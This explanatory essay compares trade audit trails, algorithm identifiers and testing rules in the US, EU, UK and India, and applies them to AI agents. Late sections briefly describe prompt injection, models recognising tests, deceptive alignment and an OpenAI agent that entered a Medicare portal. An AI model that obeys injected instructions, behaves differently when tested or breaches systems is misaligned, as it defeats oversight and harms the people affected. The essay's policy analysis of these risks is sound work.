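In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT. The SEC approved their plan in 2016. In July 2024, 14 years after the SEC proposed the rule, the exchanges and FINRA reported that the system was complete. A FINRA subsidiary runs it, and it covers US stocks and stock options.

Suppose an investor asks broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange, where 400 shares trade before the investor cancels the rest. In simplified form, the CAT receives these reports:

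| Event | Who reports it | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broker A receives the order | Broker A | Customer's code, stock, price, size, time |
| Broker A sends it to broker B | Both brokers | A routing code that appears in both reports |
| Broker B sends it to the exchange | Broker B and the exchange | A second shared routing code |
| 400 shares trade | The exchange | Price, size, time, and the orders on both sides |
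| The investor cancels 600 shares | The brokers and the exchange | Size and time |

The system's operator links the reports by matching their routing codes and gives the whole chain one order number. Both sides report each handover, so if broker B fails to report, the chain has a visible gap.

The CAT also assigns each customer a code that is the same at every broker. The broker's software runs the customer's tax number through a one-way formula and sends only the result, which the CAT converts into the code. SEC staff can then follow one person's trading across brokers without knowing who it is, and they have to ask a broker to get a name.

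The times in different firms' reports are comparable only if the firms' clocks agree. The 2016 plan requires brokers to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official US time, or within a second for orders handled manually. Exchanges must keep theirs within 0.1 milliseconds. Two brokers can meet the 50-millisecond limit and still record simultaneous events 100 milliseconds apart. On an exchange that responds in under a millisecond, a program could act and react a hundred times in that gap, so the records may not show which broker acted first. The routing codes avoid this problem within a single order, because broker B can't receive an order before broker A sends it.

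The CAT doesn't cover futures. If the events of 6 May 2010 happened again, SEC staff could trace the collapse in Accenture's share price order by order, but they would need the CFTC's records to see the E-mini sale that came before it.

### Over four times the estimate

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the consolidated audit trail (CAT) would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of over $248 million for 2025. After the SEC let them drop some requirements, they approved about $156 million for 2026. XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026) reports that the SEC approved further cuts in March 2026, including shorter data retention. The 2026 budget was then about $147 million, according to SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*.

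Much of the overrun came from data volumes, because the SEC's forecast of trading activity was far too low. The 2016 plan assumed 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, and the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. Much of the growth is in options, where market makers' programs update their quotes whenever the underlying share price moves. The median daily number of options quotes rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The cost per record was lower than planned. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million records, against $3.80 in the 2016 plan.

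But nobody who controlled the budget had much reason to keep it down. Each exchange has one vote on the committee that runs the CAT, even if the same company owns several exchanges. By FINRA's count in 2025, four exchange groups held 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers sit only on an advisory committee. SIFMA complains that brokers and their customers pay most of the cost without a say in it, while the SEC, which benefits most, has had no incentive to limit it. SIFMA represents the firms that pay, but its description of the incentives seems right.

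According to *The CAT's Ninth Life*, a summary by the law firm Katten, a federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, struck down the SEC's 2023 funding model in July 2025. The court objected that the SEC had let exchanges pass their whole share on to brokers without adequately explaining why, and had relied on outdated cost estimates. Under the replacement, which the SEC approved in March 2026, the exchanges and FINRA pay a third, buyers' brokers a third and sellers' brokers a third. The exchanges may not add a new fee to pass their third on directly, and the brokers' fees end after March 2028. The American Securities Association, a brokers' group that had won the first case, sued again eight days after the new order.

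### The end of personal data in the CAT

The original plan would have collected customers' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers. Critics objected that a hacker who got into the database could steal the details of a very large number of investors at once. They also objected that the government would be collecting everyone's trades without suspecting them of wrongdoing, which some plaintiffs argue breaches the Fourth Amendment, the US Constitution's limit on searches.

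The SEC gradually gave way on collecting customers' personal information. In 2020 it exempted the exchanges and FINRA from collecting Social Security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers, and in February 2025 it exempted the names, addresses and birth years of people in the US. In January 2026 it made these changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and let the exchanges and FINRA delete customer information they had already collected.

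This made the CAT a less attractive target but left the SEC more dependent on blue sheets whenever it needs a name. Katten notes that the blue-sheet system has been criticized for sending Social Security numbers unencrypted. The CAT, which is newer and better protected, does not hold those numbers. SIFMA wants the SEC to retire blue sheets for stocks and options and replace them with a secure way to ask brokers who is behind a suspicious pattern in the CAT. That would fix most of the problem. SIFMA also worries that regulators can download large amounts of CAT data into other systems, because a big investor's orders are sensitive even without a name attached.

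### Whether to abolish it

In April 2026 the SEC asked the public whether to eliminate the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and develop something else. The best argument for keeping it is that no other source shows orders across all US stock and options markets. FINRA retired its own order audit trail in 2021 because the CAT had replaced it, so without the CAT, supervisors would be left with completed trades and each market's separate records. They could no longer see many cancelled orders, which are the main evidence in spoofing cases.

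In NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026), Benjamin Schiffrin of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial rules, calls the CAT the SEC's most important tool against crime on Wall Street. He exaggerates in saying the SEC can watch the market in real time, since firms have until 8 a.m. the next day to report. But the data was useful after GameStop shares surged in January 2021, when SEC staff used the CAT to count the accounts trading the stock. The number rose from fewer than 10,000 a day to almost 900,000 within the month. With better records, staff could answer harder questions, but the analysis took longer than it had in 2010, and their report did not appear until October.

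The SEC wants to keep the CAT but change who runs it. In August its chair told the exchanges that he wanted to restructure the CAT using its existing infrastructure, and that the transition would probably last until late 2027 (Atkins, *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, 2026). On 20 November the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and have exchanges and brokers send substantially the same data to the SEC or a body it chooses. Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), the proposal keeps the 50-millisecond and one-second clock limits, and would require firms to check their clocks before the market opens and keep the logs for three years. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

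Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs and boost control*, puts the savings at more than $100 million a year. This figure appears to reflect savings already made, because the budget had fallen by about $101 million before the proposal. The proposal leaves the data nearly unchanged. SIFMA supports the plan (*SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail*, Traders Magazine, 2026). Better Markets also wants the SEC in charge, but points out that if Congress provides too little money, the audit trail will compete with the SEC's other work for funding.

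### Naming the algorithm in Europe

The CAT's codes identify a customer but not the program that made the decision. If a firm runs 40 strategies and one malfunctions, SEC staff have to ask the firm which one.

European records include this information. Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013 required exchange members to mark orders that came from an algorithm and identify the algorithm. MiFID II and its companion regulation extended the idea to the whole EU in January 2018. A trading venue's record of each order has one field for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision at the firm and another for the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. If a fund manager decides to sell 100,000 shares and gives the job to an execution program, the first field identifies the manager and the second contains the program's code. At a fully automated firm, both fields contain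 algorithm codes. If the client made the decision, the firm leaves the first field blank.

The firm creates the codes. Each must be unique to one set of code or one trading strategy, and the firm must use it consistently and never reassign it. The codes let a supervisor looking into a sudden price fall see which of a firm's programs were selling and pull up everything else they did that day.

But regulators can't tell from the codes whether two firms use the same software. If ten firms buy the same execution program, it may have ten different codes. A supervisor worried about herding therefore couldn't use the codes to count the firms that rely on the same language model. The codes also don't indicate whether a program uses AI, so an exchange could not use them to halt only AI traders.

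High-frequency traders that are members of an EU trading venue must keep their clocks within 100 microseconds of official time, a limit 500 times tighter than the one for US brokers. The limit is one millisecond for other algorithmic traders and one second for people who trade by voice. However, the EU has no central database of orders. Firms report completed trades to national supervisors by the end of the next working day, while each venue keeps its own order records for five years and hands them over on request. Supervisors studying a crash across several countries, such as the one Citigroup's mistaken order caused in May 2022, therefore have to collect order records from each venue.

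### India's exchange-issued identifiers

India's rules are aimed at small investors, many of whom rent trading programs that connect to their broker's systems. The securities regulator, SEBI, set out the rules in a February 2025 circular, *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading*, and they have applied to all brokers since April 2026.

Under these rules the exchange, not the firm, issues the identifier. A broker needs the exchange's permission for each algorithm it offers, companies that supply algorithms must sign up with the exchange, and every order from an algorithm carries an identifier. Investors who write their own programs have to register them only if they exceed ten orders a second, a threshold set by the exchanges. The exchange must have a kill switch that can stop the orders from a single identifier. If a rented program goes wrong in 5,000 accounts, the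 exchange can stop it in all of them without blocking those customers' other orders. A European exchange would first have to find out which codes referred to that program.

SEBI also separates algorithms whose logic users can see and reproduce from "black box" ones. The supplier of a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a report on each algorithm, and register it again if its logic changes. A trading agent built on a language model would probably count as a black box, because nobody can write out its logic in full. It's unclear whether every update to the underlying model would count as a change. The threshold of ten orders a second also makes little sense for such agents, because one that reads the news and places three large orders a day could lose a customer's savings while staying far below it.

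### Identifiers and logs for AI agents

Alan Chan and colleagues suggested something similar for AI in general in *IDs for AI Systems* (2024). Each running copy of a system, such as one chat session, would have an identifier that people dealing with it could use to look up who deployed it, what safety certificates it holds and whether similar systems have caused incidents. An investigator would know whom to question, and anyone harmed would know whom to ask to shut that copy down. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most justified where an AI system can affect the world a lot, such as when it makes payments or contacts people.

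*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) went further, proposing shared technical systems outside the agents, including ways to tie an agent's actions to a legally responsible person, report incidents and undo harmful actions. Parts of this are being built. In October 2025 the payment network Visa introduced a protocol in which shopping agents sign their requests cryptographically, so a shop can check that an approved agent sent them. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and control what they can access.

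Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. The companies that provide and use these systems must keep the logs for at least six months, and authorities can request them. Like the Act's other high-risk duties, the logging duty faces postponement and would not cover AI-based trading.

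### Anonymous agents

Market records are nearly complete because orders can reach an exchange only through its members. Exchanges enforce the use of identifiers by rejecting orders that lack one. Chan and colleagues hope that businesses dealing with AI agents will have a similar effect, since they could refuse agents without an identifier or limit what those agents can do.

Agent identifiers are hard to enforce on most websites because those sites also serve people who don't identify themselves. An agent that drops its identifier and opens an ordinary browser looks like any other anonymous visitor, so a shop that wants to refuse it must find some other way to tell it apart from a person. Exchanges avoid this problem because their human traders have to identify themselves too. Agent identifiers should therefore work best where people already have to prove who they are, such as banks, payment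 networks and company accounts.

Audit trails and identifiers would help less with agents that break in. The OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal is unlikely to have presented an identifier. Even if its requests had carried one, Services Australia did not know of the breach until OpenAI emailed, so nobody there would have looked it up. A duty to keep logs would not have helped either, because OpenAI already had the records and was slow to search them.

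### What an agent's record would contain

The CAT works because an order contains the same few items everywhere, and even so the system took 14 years to complete. An agent's log, by contrast, may include instructions, pages it has read, messages, code and payments. A common format is feasible for some of this. When an agent uses a tool, such as a payment service or a file system, the software can record which tool it used, with what inputs, when and for whom. A supervisor could use these records to find every payment over $10,000, but not every misleading email.

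The CAT's linking method may carry over better than its format. Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents, and a company investigating a bad result has to trace it back through them. If both agents' systems recorded a shared code for each handover, the company could rebuild the chain as the CAT's operator does and notice any missing reports. This is easy enough when one company runs all the agents, but if an agent hands work to another company's agent, that company has no duty to report anything.

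An agent's identity is also less stable than a customer's or a program's. Its behaviour depends on the model, the instructions, the tools it can use and what it remembers from earlier work. If the developer updates the model, the agent may act differently under the same identifier. The European codes avoid part of this problem because each refers to a particular set of code or trading strategy. An agent's identifier would need to point to a record of each version and the date of each change.

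### Access to the logs

US securities law entitles the SEC to brokers' and exchanges' records, so the SEC didn't need a new right of access to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). No authority has a comparable right to the records of AI agents in general. The EU's AI Act gives authorities access to the logs of high-risk systems, but it doesn't create a central store, and it requires logs to be kept for at least six months, compared with five years for European order records.

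A central store of agents' activity would face much stronger privacy objections than the CAT did. Removing names protects investors reasonably well, because an order for 1,000 shares reveals little about the person who placed it. But the logs of an agent that handles someone's email and medical appointments would identify that person even with the name removed. The older blue-sheet arrangement is probably the better model. Developers and companies would keep the logs, and a regulator could demand the relevant part after an incident. Investigations would be slower, but there would be no central database to hack.

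## Testing and approving trading algorithms

After something goes wrong, audit trails help supervisors work out what an algorithm did. European rules also require checks meant to catch faulty algorithms before they trade, and firms do nearly all of this work themselves. Under RTS 6, the MiFID II standard that also sets pre-trade controls, a firm must test each algorithm, have a designated person approve it, release it cautiously and review it every year, but it does not need a supervisor's approval before release.

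### From design to first trade

A firm that writes a market-making program for Dutch shares needs a written method for developing and testing such programs. Under the European Commission's text, the method should aim for a program that does only what the firm intends, follows the exchange's rules, keeps working in stressed markets, avoids making trading disorderly and can be switched off by staff. Someone designated by senior management must then authorise the release.

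The firm runs most of these tests in an environment separate from its live systems, so that a faulty program can't send real orders. It may use the exchange's, its broker's or a software vendor's test environment, but remains fully responsible for the testing.

Conformance testing is a narrower check that the program works with the exchange's matching engine as intended and reads the exchange's data correctly. A program that read a price of 1,002 cents as €1,002 would fail. The firm must repeat the check if the exchange materially changes its systems.

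Before the program trades, the firm sets limits on how many different shares it can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the size of its positions and how many venues it can use. RTS 6 gives no figures. This firm might begin with three shares on one exchange and a position of at most €50,000, then raise the limits as the results come in. A program that has worked for years on another exchange still needs to start cautiously on a new one and be monitored more closely than usual.

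If a program only picks investments and people carry out the trades by hand, it is exempt from the testing duties.

### The yearly review

Every year the firm's risk managers write a validation report on its algorithms, its controls and its overall compliance with the law. The internal auditors check the report, senior management approves it, and the firm must fix any deficiencies.

As part of this review, the firm runs stress tests at twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest volume of trades it handled in the previous six months. This window can miss an earlier, higher peak. Suppose the firm handled 50 million messages on one day during a panic in January, but never more than 20 million a day from February to July. A test in August would use at most 40 million, fewer than the firm has already handled. The EU standard for exchanges used a five-year peak, which largely avoids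 this problem.

ESMA accepts that the message test is fairly simple but the trade test is harder, because a trade involves every step from creating the order to processing it after execution. ESMA asks firms for evidence that gives reasonable assurance.

These stress tests measure capacity, but a program with plenty of capacity can still make terrible trades. Knight Capital's router, which executed millions of trades in 45 minutes, would probably have done well on them. Knight's new code would probably also have passed tests in a separate environment, because the fault lay in how it was installed. RTS 6 requires a designated person to review any material change to live systems beforehand, but a reviewer could have approved Knight's plan without checking all eight servers. A low cap on positions for the first day would have had a better chance of limiting the losses, provided it blocked orders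 automatically.

### What stays inside the firm

Under Article 17 of MiFID II, a firm that trades by algorithm must notify its home supervisor and the supervisor of each venue where it does so. After that, the supervisors receive information only if they ask for it. The home supervisor may require the firm, once or regularly, to describe its strategies, the limits on its systems, its main controls and its tests. It may also ask for more information about the systems at any time, and it must pass what it receives to the venue's supervisor on request.

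The firm otherwise keeps the validation report, the test results, the records of changes and the code. The article doesn't mention source code, though its wording on further information looks broad enough to cover it.

The arrangement spares supervisors from testing every program themselves, which they could not do. But a supervisor won't hear about a badly tested algorithm unless it asks or the algorithm causes trouble. Firms can also describe their trading in ways that are hard to compare, because neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 defines what counts as a single strategy. A firm that makes markets in 500 shares on six venues could report one strategy or 3,000. ESMA now expects each strategy to have a defined trading objective and to produce behaviour that supervisors can observe and distinguish from that of other strategies.

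### Registering developers in the US

American rules for testing started as advice. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09*, published in March 2015, listed practices that firms should consider, many of them responses to problems its staff had found in investigations. Several resemble those in RTS 6, such as a separate test environment, a limited pilot phase and a review of test results before each release. FINRA also suggested that people other than the developers test the program, and that firms archive old versions of the code. It also recommended keeping a plain summary of what each algorithm is for, so that compliance staff and regulators don't have to start by reading the code.

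The notice created no new duties, and following it doesn't guarantee that a firm has met its existing ones. FINRA's next step was a binding rule, which the SEC (2016) approved. It requires the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, and those who supervise this work day to day, to register as securities traders. They have to pass an examination and keep up their training, just as human traders do. FINRA reasoned that developers who knew the law would be less likely to write programs that broke it.

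If a head trader designs a strategy and a lead developer runs the team that writes it, both must register, but the junior developers don't have to. If the firm buys a finished algorithm and doesn't significantly modify it, nobody has to register as its developer, though the person who monitors its trading must still register.

The rule is sensible but modest. It ensures that someone at the firm knows both the strategy and the law, but doesn't require anyone to test the program.

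### The fight over source code

The CFTC tried to go much further with Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), proposed in 2015, which would have been the closest American equivalent of RTS 6. Firms that used algorithms to trade futures through direct electronic access would have had to register with the CFTC, even if they held no customers' money. According to Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, registered firms that traded by algorithm would also have had to keep a repository of their source code, which CFTC staff could inspect without a subpoena, a formal demand for evidence that the recipient can challenge in court.

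Supporters of giving the CFTC access to code argued that regulated firms already have to show it their trading records on request, and that code is another record that helps to explain a disruption. Trading firms answered that code is far more sensitive than a record of past orders because it reveals how the firm will trade in the future, and anyone who obtained it could copy the strategy or trade against it. In 2016 the CFTC proposed a compromise under which its commissioners would have to approve a request for code. This did little to calm the industry, according to JD Supra's *CFTC Withdraws Regulation AT and Proposes New Electronic Trading Risk Principles*.

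The proposal then stalled until 25 June 2020, when the commissioners withdrew it by three votes to two. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, thought its controls were too prescriptive and would not have kept up with technology, according to the Jim Hamilton Blog (2020). Commissioner Brian Quintenz, whose remarks FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reported, called access to code without a subpoena "likely unconstitutional". On the same day the CFTC proposed a replacement, which it adopted that December:

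| | Regulation AT | Risk principles of 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who has the duties | Trading firms, their brokers and exchanges | Exchanges |
| Registration | Required for more trading firms | No new requirement |
| Source code | Open to staff without a subpoena | Subpoena needed |
| Controls | Specified in the rule | Each exchange chooses its own |

The three principles require exchanges to have rules that prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. Commissioner Rostin Behnam voted against them, writing that he wanted meaningful policy on automated trading and that the principles did not provide it (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles*, 2020).

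The industry was probably right about source code. The CFTC lost little by giving up routine access, because it can still subpoena code when it investigates. Its staff would have struggled to learn much from the code alone, since a program's behaviour also depends on its settings and on market data. Behnam's complaint is stronger on testing. The principles do not require trading firms to test their algorithms, so when the CFTC withdrew the proposal, it dropped the useful parts along with the disputed one.

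### How well firms comply

The best evidence on compliance comes from the UK, where the FCA has reviewed firms twice. In 2018 it found that firms were working to reduce the risks of algorithmic trading but needed to do better in several areas, including recording how they developed and tested algorithms and identifying which of their trading was algorithmic.

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms of various sizes that trade their own money. Self-assessments had improved since 2018, and most firms had a clear definition of a material change. Firms released algorithms slowly, and some began with small pilot trades that they examined closely. Some firms went beyond the law by requiring a senior manager to approve every change, however small, or by looking for changes that staff had wrongly classed as minor.

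Other firms left parts of RTS 6 out of their self-assessments or had out-of-date policies. Some tested their algorithms against too few market scenarios. Some paid more attention to whether an algorithm worked than to whether it might abuse the market, and checked for abuse only after it had traded. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some didn't properly understand how the vendor had developed the algorithms.

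The FCA gave every firm individual feedback and used attestations with two of them, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025). In an attestation, a firm formally confirms that it is meeting a requirement.

This is moderately encouraging, but the sample is small and contains no banks, and the review relied heavily on documents the firms wrote about themselves. The FCA also reports its findings as "most", "many" or "some" firms, so nobody can measure the improvement since 2018.

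### When retraining counts as a change

RTS 6 doesn't mention AI. Its testing rules depend on whether a change is material, which makes sense for a program that stays the same until a developer edits it. A machine-learning system may change every week because the firm retrains it on new data, even though nobody edits the code.

ESMA's briefing of February 2026 deals with this by defining a material change broadly, as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. Its list of changes after which firms should consider new tests includes retraining a machine-learning component and replacing a data supplier. FINRA generally doesn't count a new data supplier as a significant modification, because its definition covers changes to the code that affect the strategy's logic. FINRA uses that definition to decide who must register, not what to retest, but a definition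 based on code fits machine learning badly, because retraining can change every decision a model makes without changing the code around it.

ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. For example, a firm might require new tests only if an update changes the average order size by more than 5%. If it retrains the model every week and the average order grows by 1% each time, no update triggers a test, but after a year the orders are about 68% larger. The firm can fix this by comparing each new version with the last one it tested in full, instead of last week's version. The fifth update would then trigger a test, because the orders would have grown by 5.1%.

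### Explaining what the model does

RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable and that firms must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. It also expects supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in their yearly self-assessments.

That is a broad reading of a rule about staff knowledge, and the briefing isn't binding. How hard it is to comply depends on what counts as an explanation. A firm can say which data a neural network uses, what it predicts and how its orders change when one input changes, but usually not why the network sold 400 shares instead of 300 at 10:32. A language model will give a reason if asked, but the reason may not describe how it reached the decision.

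A supervisor could not determine how a language model will behave just by reading its source code. The model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, which an inspector can't read as instructions. Running the model on inputs the supervisor chooses would be more informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, studies advanced models this way.

ESMA's reading matters more because the EU AI Act adds little here as long as AI-based trading stays off its high-risk list, which ESMA notes is subject to annual review. A trading system that deals directly with people may have to disclose that it is AI. The UK also seems likely to rely on its existing rules. Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said in October 2026 that the FCA would not call for new legislation on AI (Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change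 on AI* (2026)).

### The case against one-time validation

In *The Agentic Regulator*, Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue that model risk management, the process by which banks rate, validate and monitor the mathematical models they use, can't cope with generative AI at all. In the US, this process developed around SR 11-7, guidance that bank supervisors issued in 2011.

Kurshan and colleagues find a fault in each stage. Rating a model's risk assumes that the model and its data are stable. Initial validation checks the model's assumptions, code and performance once, but a generative model can respond differently to the same input, and an agent's behaviour can change as it interacts with its surroundings. Monitoring is often done through periodic manual reviews, which are too slow for a system that acts all day.

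They propose four layers of oversight instead. Software beside each model would enforce limits within milliseconds, and a second set of modules would apply the firm's policies and the relevant laws to all its models. Regulators would run their own agents to look for dangerous patterns in anonymised data from many firms. Independent auditors would form the fourth layer.

The criticism applies less to RTS 6 than to the bank guidance. RTS 6 already combines testing with pre-trade controls and real-time monitoring, which must produce alerts within five seconds, so firms that trade by algorithm have something like the first two layers. They have nothing like the third, because no European supervisor watches all firms' algorithms as they trade. If those algorithms herd, each firm's own monitoring might show nothing unusual. But a regulator's agent would also be a model that changes and makes mistakes,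 and somebody would have to validate it. Simple programs that count and compare orders would be a safer start.

### What to retest in an AI agent

The test of a material change works reasonably well outside trading, because most of ESMA's examples have a counterpart for an AI agent:

| Change to a trading algorithm | Counterpart for an AI agent |
| --- | --- |
| A new way of setting price, timing or quantity | New instructions |
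| Trading in new instruments or venues | New kinds of task, or access to new systems |
| Different risk thresholds or kill switch logic | A higher spending limit or fewer approvals |
| A new data feed or outside supplier | A different model, or a new version of the same one |
| Retraining a machine-learning component | Further training, or notes the agent saves for later use |

The last row is the hardest to handle because some agents save notes from one task and use them in the next, so their behaviour can change without any engineer intending it. A customer service agent might note that a refund ended a complaint quickly, and after a few hundred such notes it might offer refunds to almost everyone. This is ESMA's accumulation problem, but with no update to trigger a review. The company would have to retest on a schedule, for example by giving the agent the same 200 cases every week and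 comparing its refunds with those of the version it approved. It could also delete the notes regularly, but that would make the agent less useful.

Many companies will build their agents on another company's general-purpose model, which puts them in the same position as the trading firms that relied on their vendors' simulations. The supplier tests the model for general abilities and dangers, but it can't know that a particular customer will use it to approve insurance claims. Each customer therefore needs its own tests. Where the supplier allows it, the customer should also stay on one version, so that the model doesn't change without warning. When the supplier retires that version, the customer has to switch and test again.

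### Inputs that nobody can list

A trading program receives prices, quantities and other data of known types. Exchanges have records of past markets, so a firm can replay the flash crash of 6 May 2010 and see what its program would have done. The replay is imperfect because the recorded traders don't respond to the new program's orders. This problem is much worse for an AI agent. If the agent emails a supplier to negotiate a price, the tester has to invent the supplier's reply or get another model to write one.

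An agent that reads email and websites can also come across almost any text, including instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page for it to follow, a technique called prompt injection. Testing an agent against past attacks is less useful than testing a trading algorithm against past crashes, because an attacker can study a defence and write something new.

Testers can only sample what an agent may encounter. If an agent completes 1,000 varied test tasks without a serious failure, testers can be 95% confident that its true rate of serious failure is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 30 serious failures a day for an agent that handles 10,000 tasks a day. The calculation also assumes that the test tasks resemble the real ones, which is hardest to ensure for the unusual inputs that matter most.

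### Models that recognise a test

The testing rules in RTS 6 rely on a program behaving the same way in a test as it does in the market, but software can be designed to behave differently when tested. In 2015, US authorities revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained a program that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that program, whereas a language model might learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. During a safety evaluation in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it thought the evaluators were testing it.

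A model can recognise a test without cheating on it. But Kurshan and colleagues warn of deceptive alignment, in which a model hides goals that conflict with its developer's, and argue that it undermines even the most advanced testing. If that happened, a clean test result would be very weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests. A model could also behave better in tests for innocent reasons, for example because it learned in training to be more careful with tasks that look artificial.

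The separate test environment is the weak point, because the model may easily spot invented customers and fake bank accounts. Testers can make it more realistic by using records of real work with the personal details removed. They can also check whether the model's behaviour changes when they add or remove signs of a test.

The limited first deployment is more promising because the work is real, so there is nothing artificial for the model to notice. A company could let an agent issue refunds of up to €20 to one group of customers, have staff check every refund, and widen its authority only if the results are good. The agent might still behave differently once it controls larger sums, so staff would need to check every refund again each time the company raised the limit.

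## Rules on speed and message volume

Testing rules deal with one firm's programs at a time, so they don't address the race for speed between firms. Each firm buys faster equipment to keep up with the others, and a firm that stops buying loses money to those that continue.

### A race lasting millionths of a second

The market maker in the earlier example was offering 200 shares at $10.02 when the price jumped to $10.10 on another exchange. If it and five HFT firms with identical equipment see the new price at the same instant, the market maker sends a cancellation and the others send orders to buy. The matching engine handles messages one at a time, so tiny random delays decide which comes first, and the market maker wins one race in six. It loses $16 when it loses a race, so each jump costs it $13.33 on average. If there is one jump for every ten times it buys and sells 200 shares, it must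 recover $1.33 from each round trip, a third of the $4 it earns. It therefore quotes a wider spread, which all investors pay.

This example follows an argument by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). Even when everybody learns the news at once, an exchange that processes messages in order of arrival lets the firm whose message arrives first profit from it. Firms then spend money on microwave links and faster chips to be first, although the price would have been corrected a few microseconds later without them.

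Measuring these races was difficult because ordinary market data omit orders that arrive too late to trade, since these never change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's full message records, which include failed attempts to trade or cancel. The FCA, where two of the three researchers worked, used its legal powers to obtain the records, which cover nine weeks in 2015 and the 350 largest UK-listed companies.

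The average top-100 share had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds, and in about 4% of races the winning message had arrived second. Races made up about 22% of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

The average race was worth only about £2. The researchers put the cost at roughly half a basis point of the value traded, or 50p on a £10,000 trade, and estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. If other exchanges resemble London, the total across the world's stock markets is about $5 billion a year. The races are a reason to improve the design of markets, but the cost to any one investor is too small to be a strong reason to shut HFT firms out.

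### Charging for orders that don't trade

Exchanges have usually charged for trades and let firms send orders for free, so a firm that sends 10,000 orders to make one trade may pay no more than a firm that sends one. Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act of 2013, which also introduced the flag for algorithmic orders, required exchanges to charge extra for excessive use of their systems and to limit the ratio of orders to trades. The Act required HFT firms to hold a licence, even if they traded only their own money.

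MiFID II extended the ratio across the EU. For each member and each instrument, the venue divides the number of orders by the number of trades and subtracts one. A firm that sends 10,000 orders and makes 100 trades has a ratio of 99. The venue repeats the calculation with share volumes, because otherwise the firm could lower its ratio by making many one-share trades. But each venue sets its own maximum, and a venue that wants HFT firms' business has little reason to set a low one.

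Evidence on message charges comes mainly from three that began in 2012:

- In Canada, the regulator of brokers started to charge firms according to their messages. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, found that messages dropped by 30% and spreads widened by 9%.
- The Italian stock exchange began charging members with high order-to-trade ratios. Friederich and Payne (2015), in *Order-to-Trade Ratios and Market Liquidity*, found that fewer shares were waiting in the book and trading became more expensive.
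- The Oslo exchange charged members that sent more than 70 orders per trade, but did not count orders that stayed in the book for over a second. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard (2018), in *Throttling Hyperactive Robots*, found little effect on trading costs.

Oslo's exemption probably explains much of the difference. A market maker has to cancel often to avoid stale quotes, so a charge on every message raises the cost of quoting. Message limits inside firms, which stop a faulty program, don't have this drawback because a well-run firm rarely reaches them.

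### Larger price steps and taxes

The tick size is the smallest amount by which a price can change. If the tick is very small, a program can go to the front of the queue by offering a hundredth of a cent more, and its rivals respond by updating their own orders. Germany's law required exchanges to set a suitable minimum tick size. Under MiFID II, the tick depends on a share's price and how often it trades. For shares priced between €20 and €50, the tick ranges from half a cent for the most traded to 20 cents for the least traded.

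France's market regulator, the AMF, studied the change in 2018 and found that where the tick grew, more shares were waiting at the best prices and traders sent fewer messages, but spreads tended to widen. A larger tick also doesn't stop traders from competing on speed, because those who can't offer a better price still race to be first in the queue at the same price.

The US is moving in the opposite direction. In 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent tick for stocks whose spreads the existing minimum held at a cent. Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Landmark Rollback of Core Regulation NMS Requirements* (2026) reports that the SEC has delayed the change by a year, to November 2027.

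France introduced a tax on high-frequency trading in August 2012, and Italy followed in 2013. Both taxes applied to orders that a firm cancelled or changed within half a second. France charged 0.01% of the value of these orders above 80% of the firm's total, and Italy charged 0.02% above 60%. A firm that sent orders worth €100 million and cancelled 95% of them that quickly would owe €1,500 in France and €7,000 in Italy.

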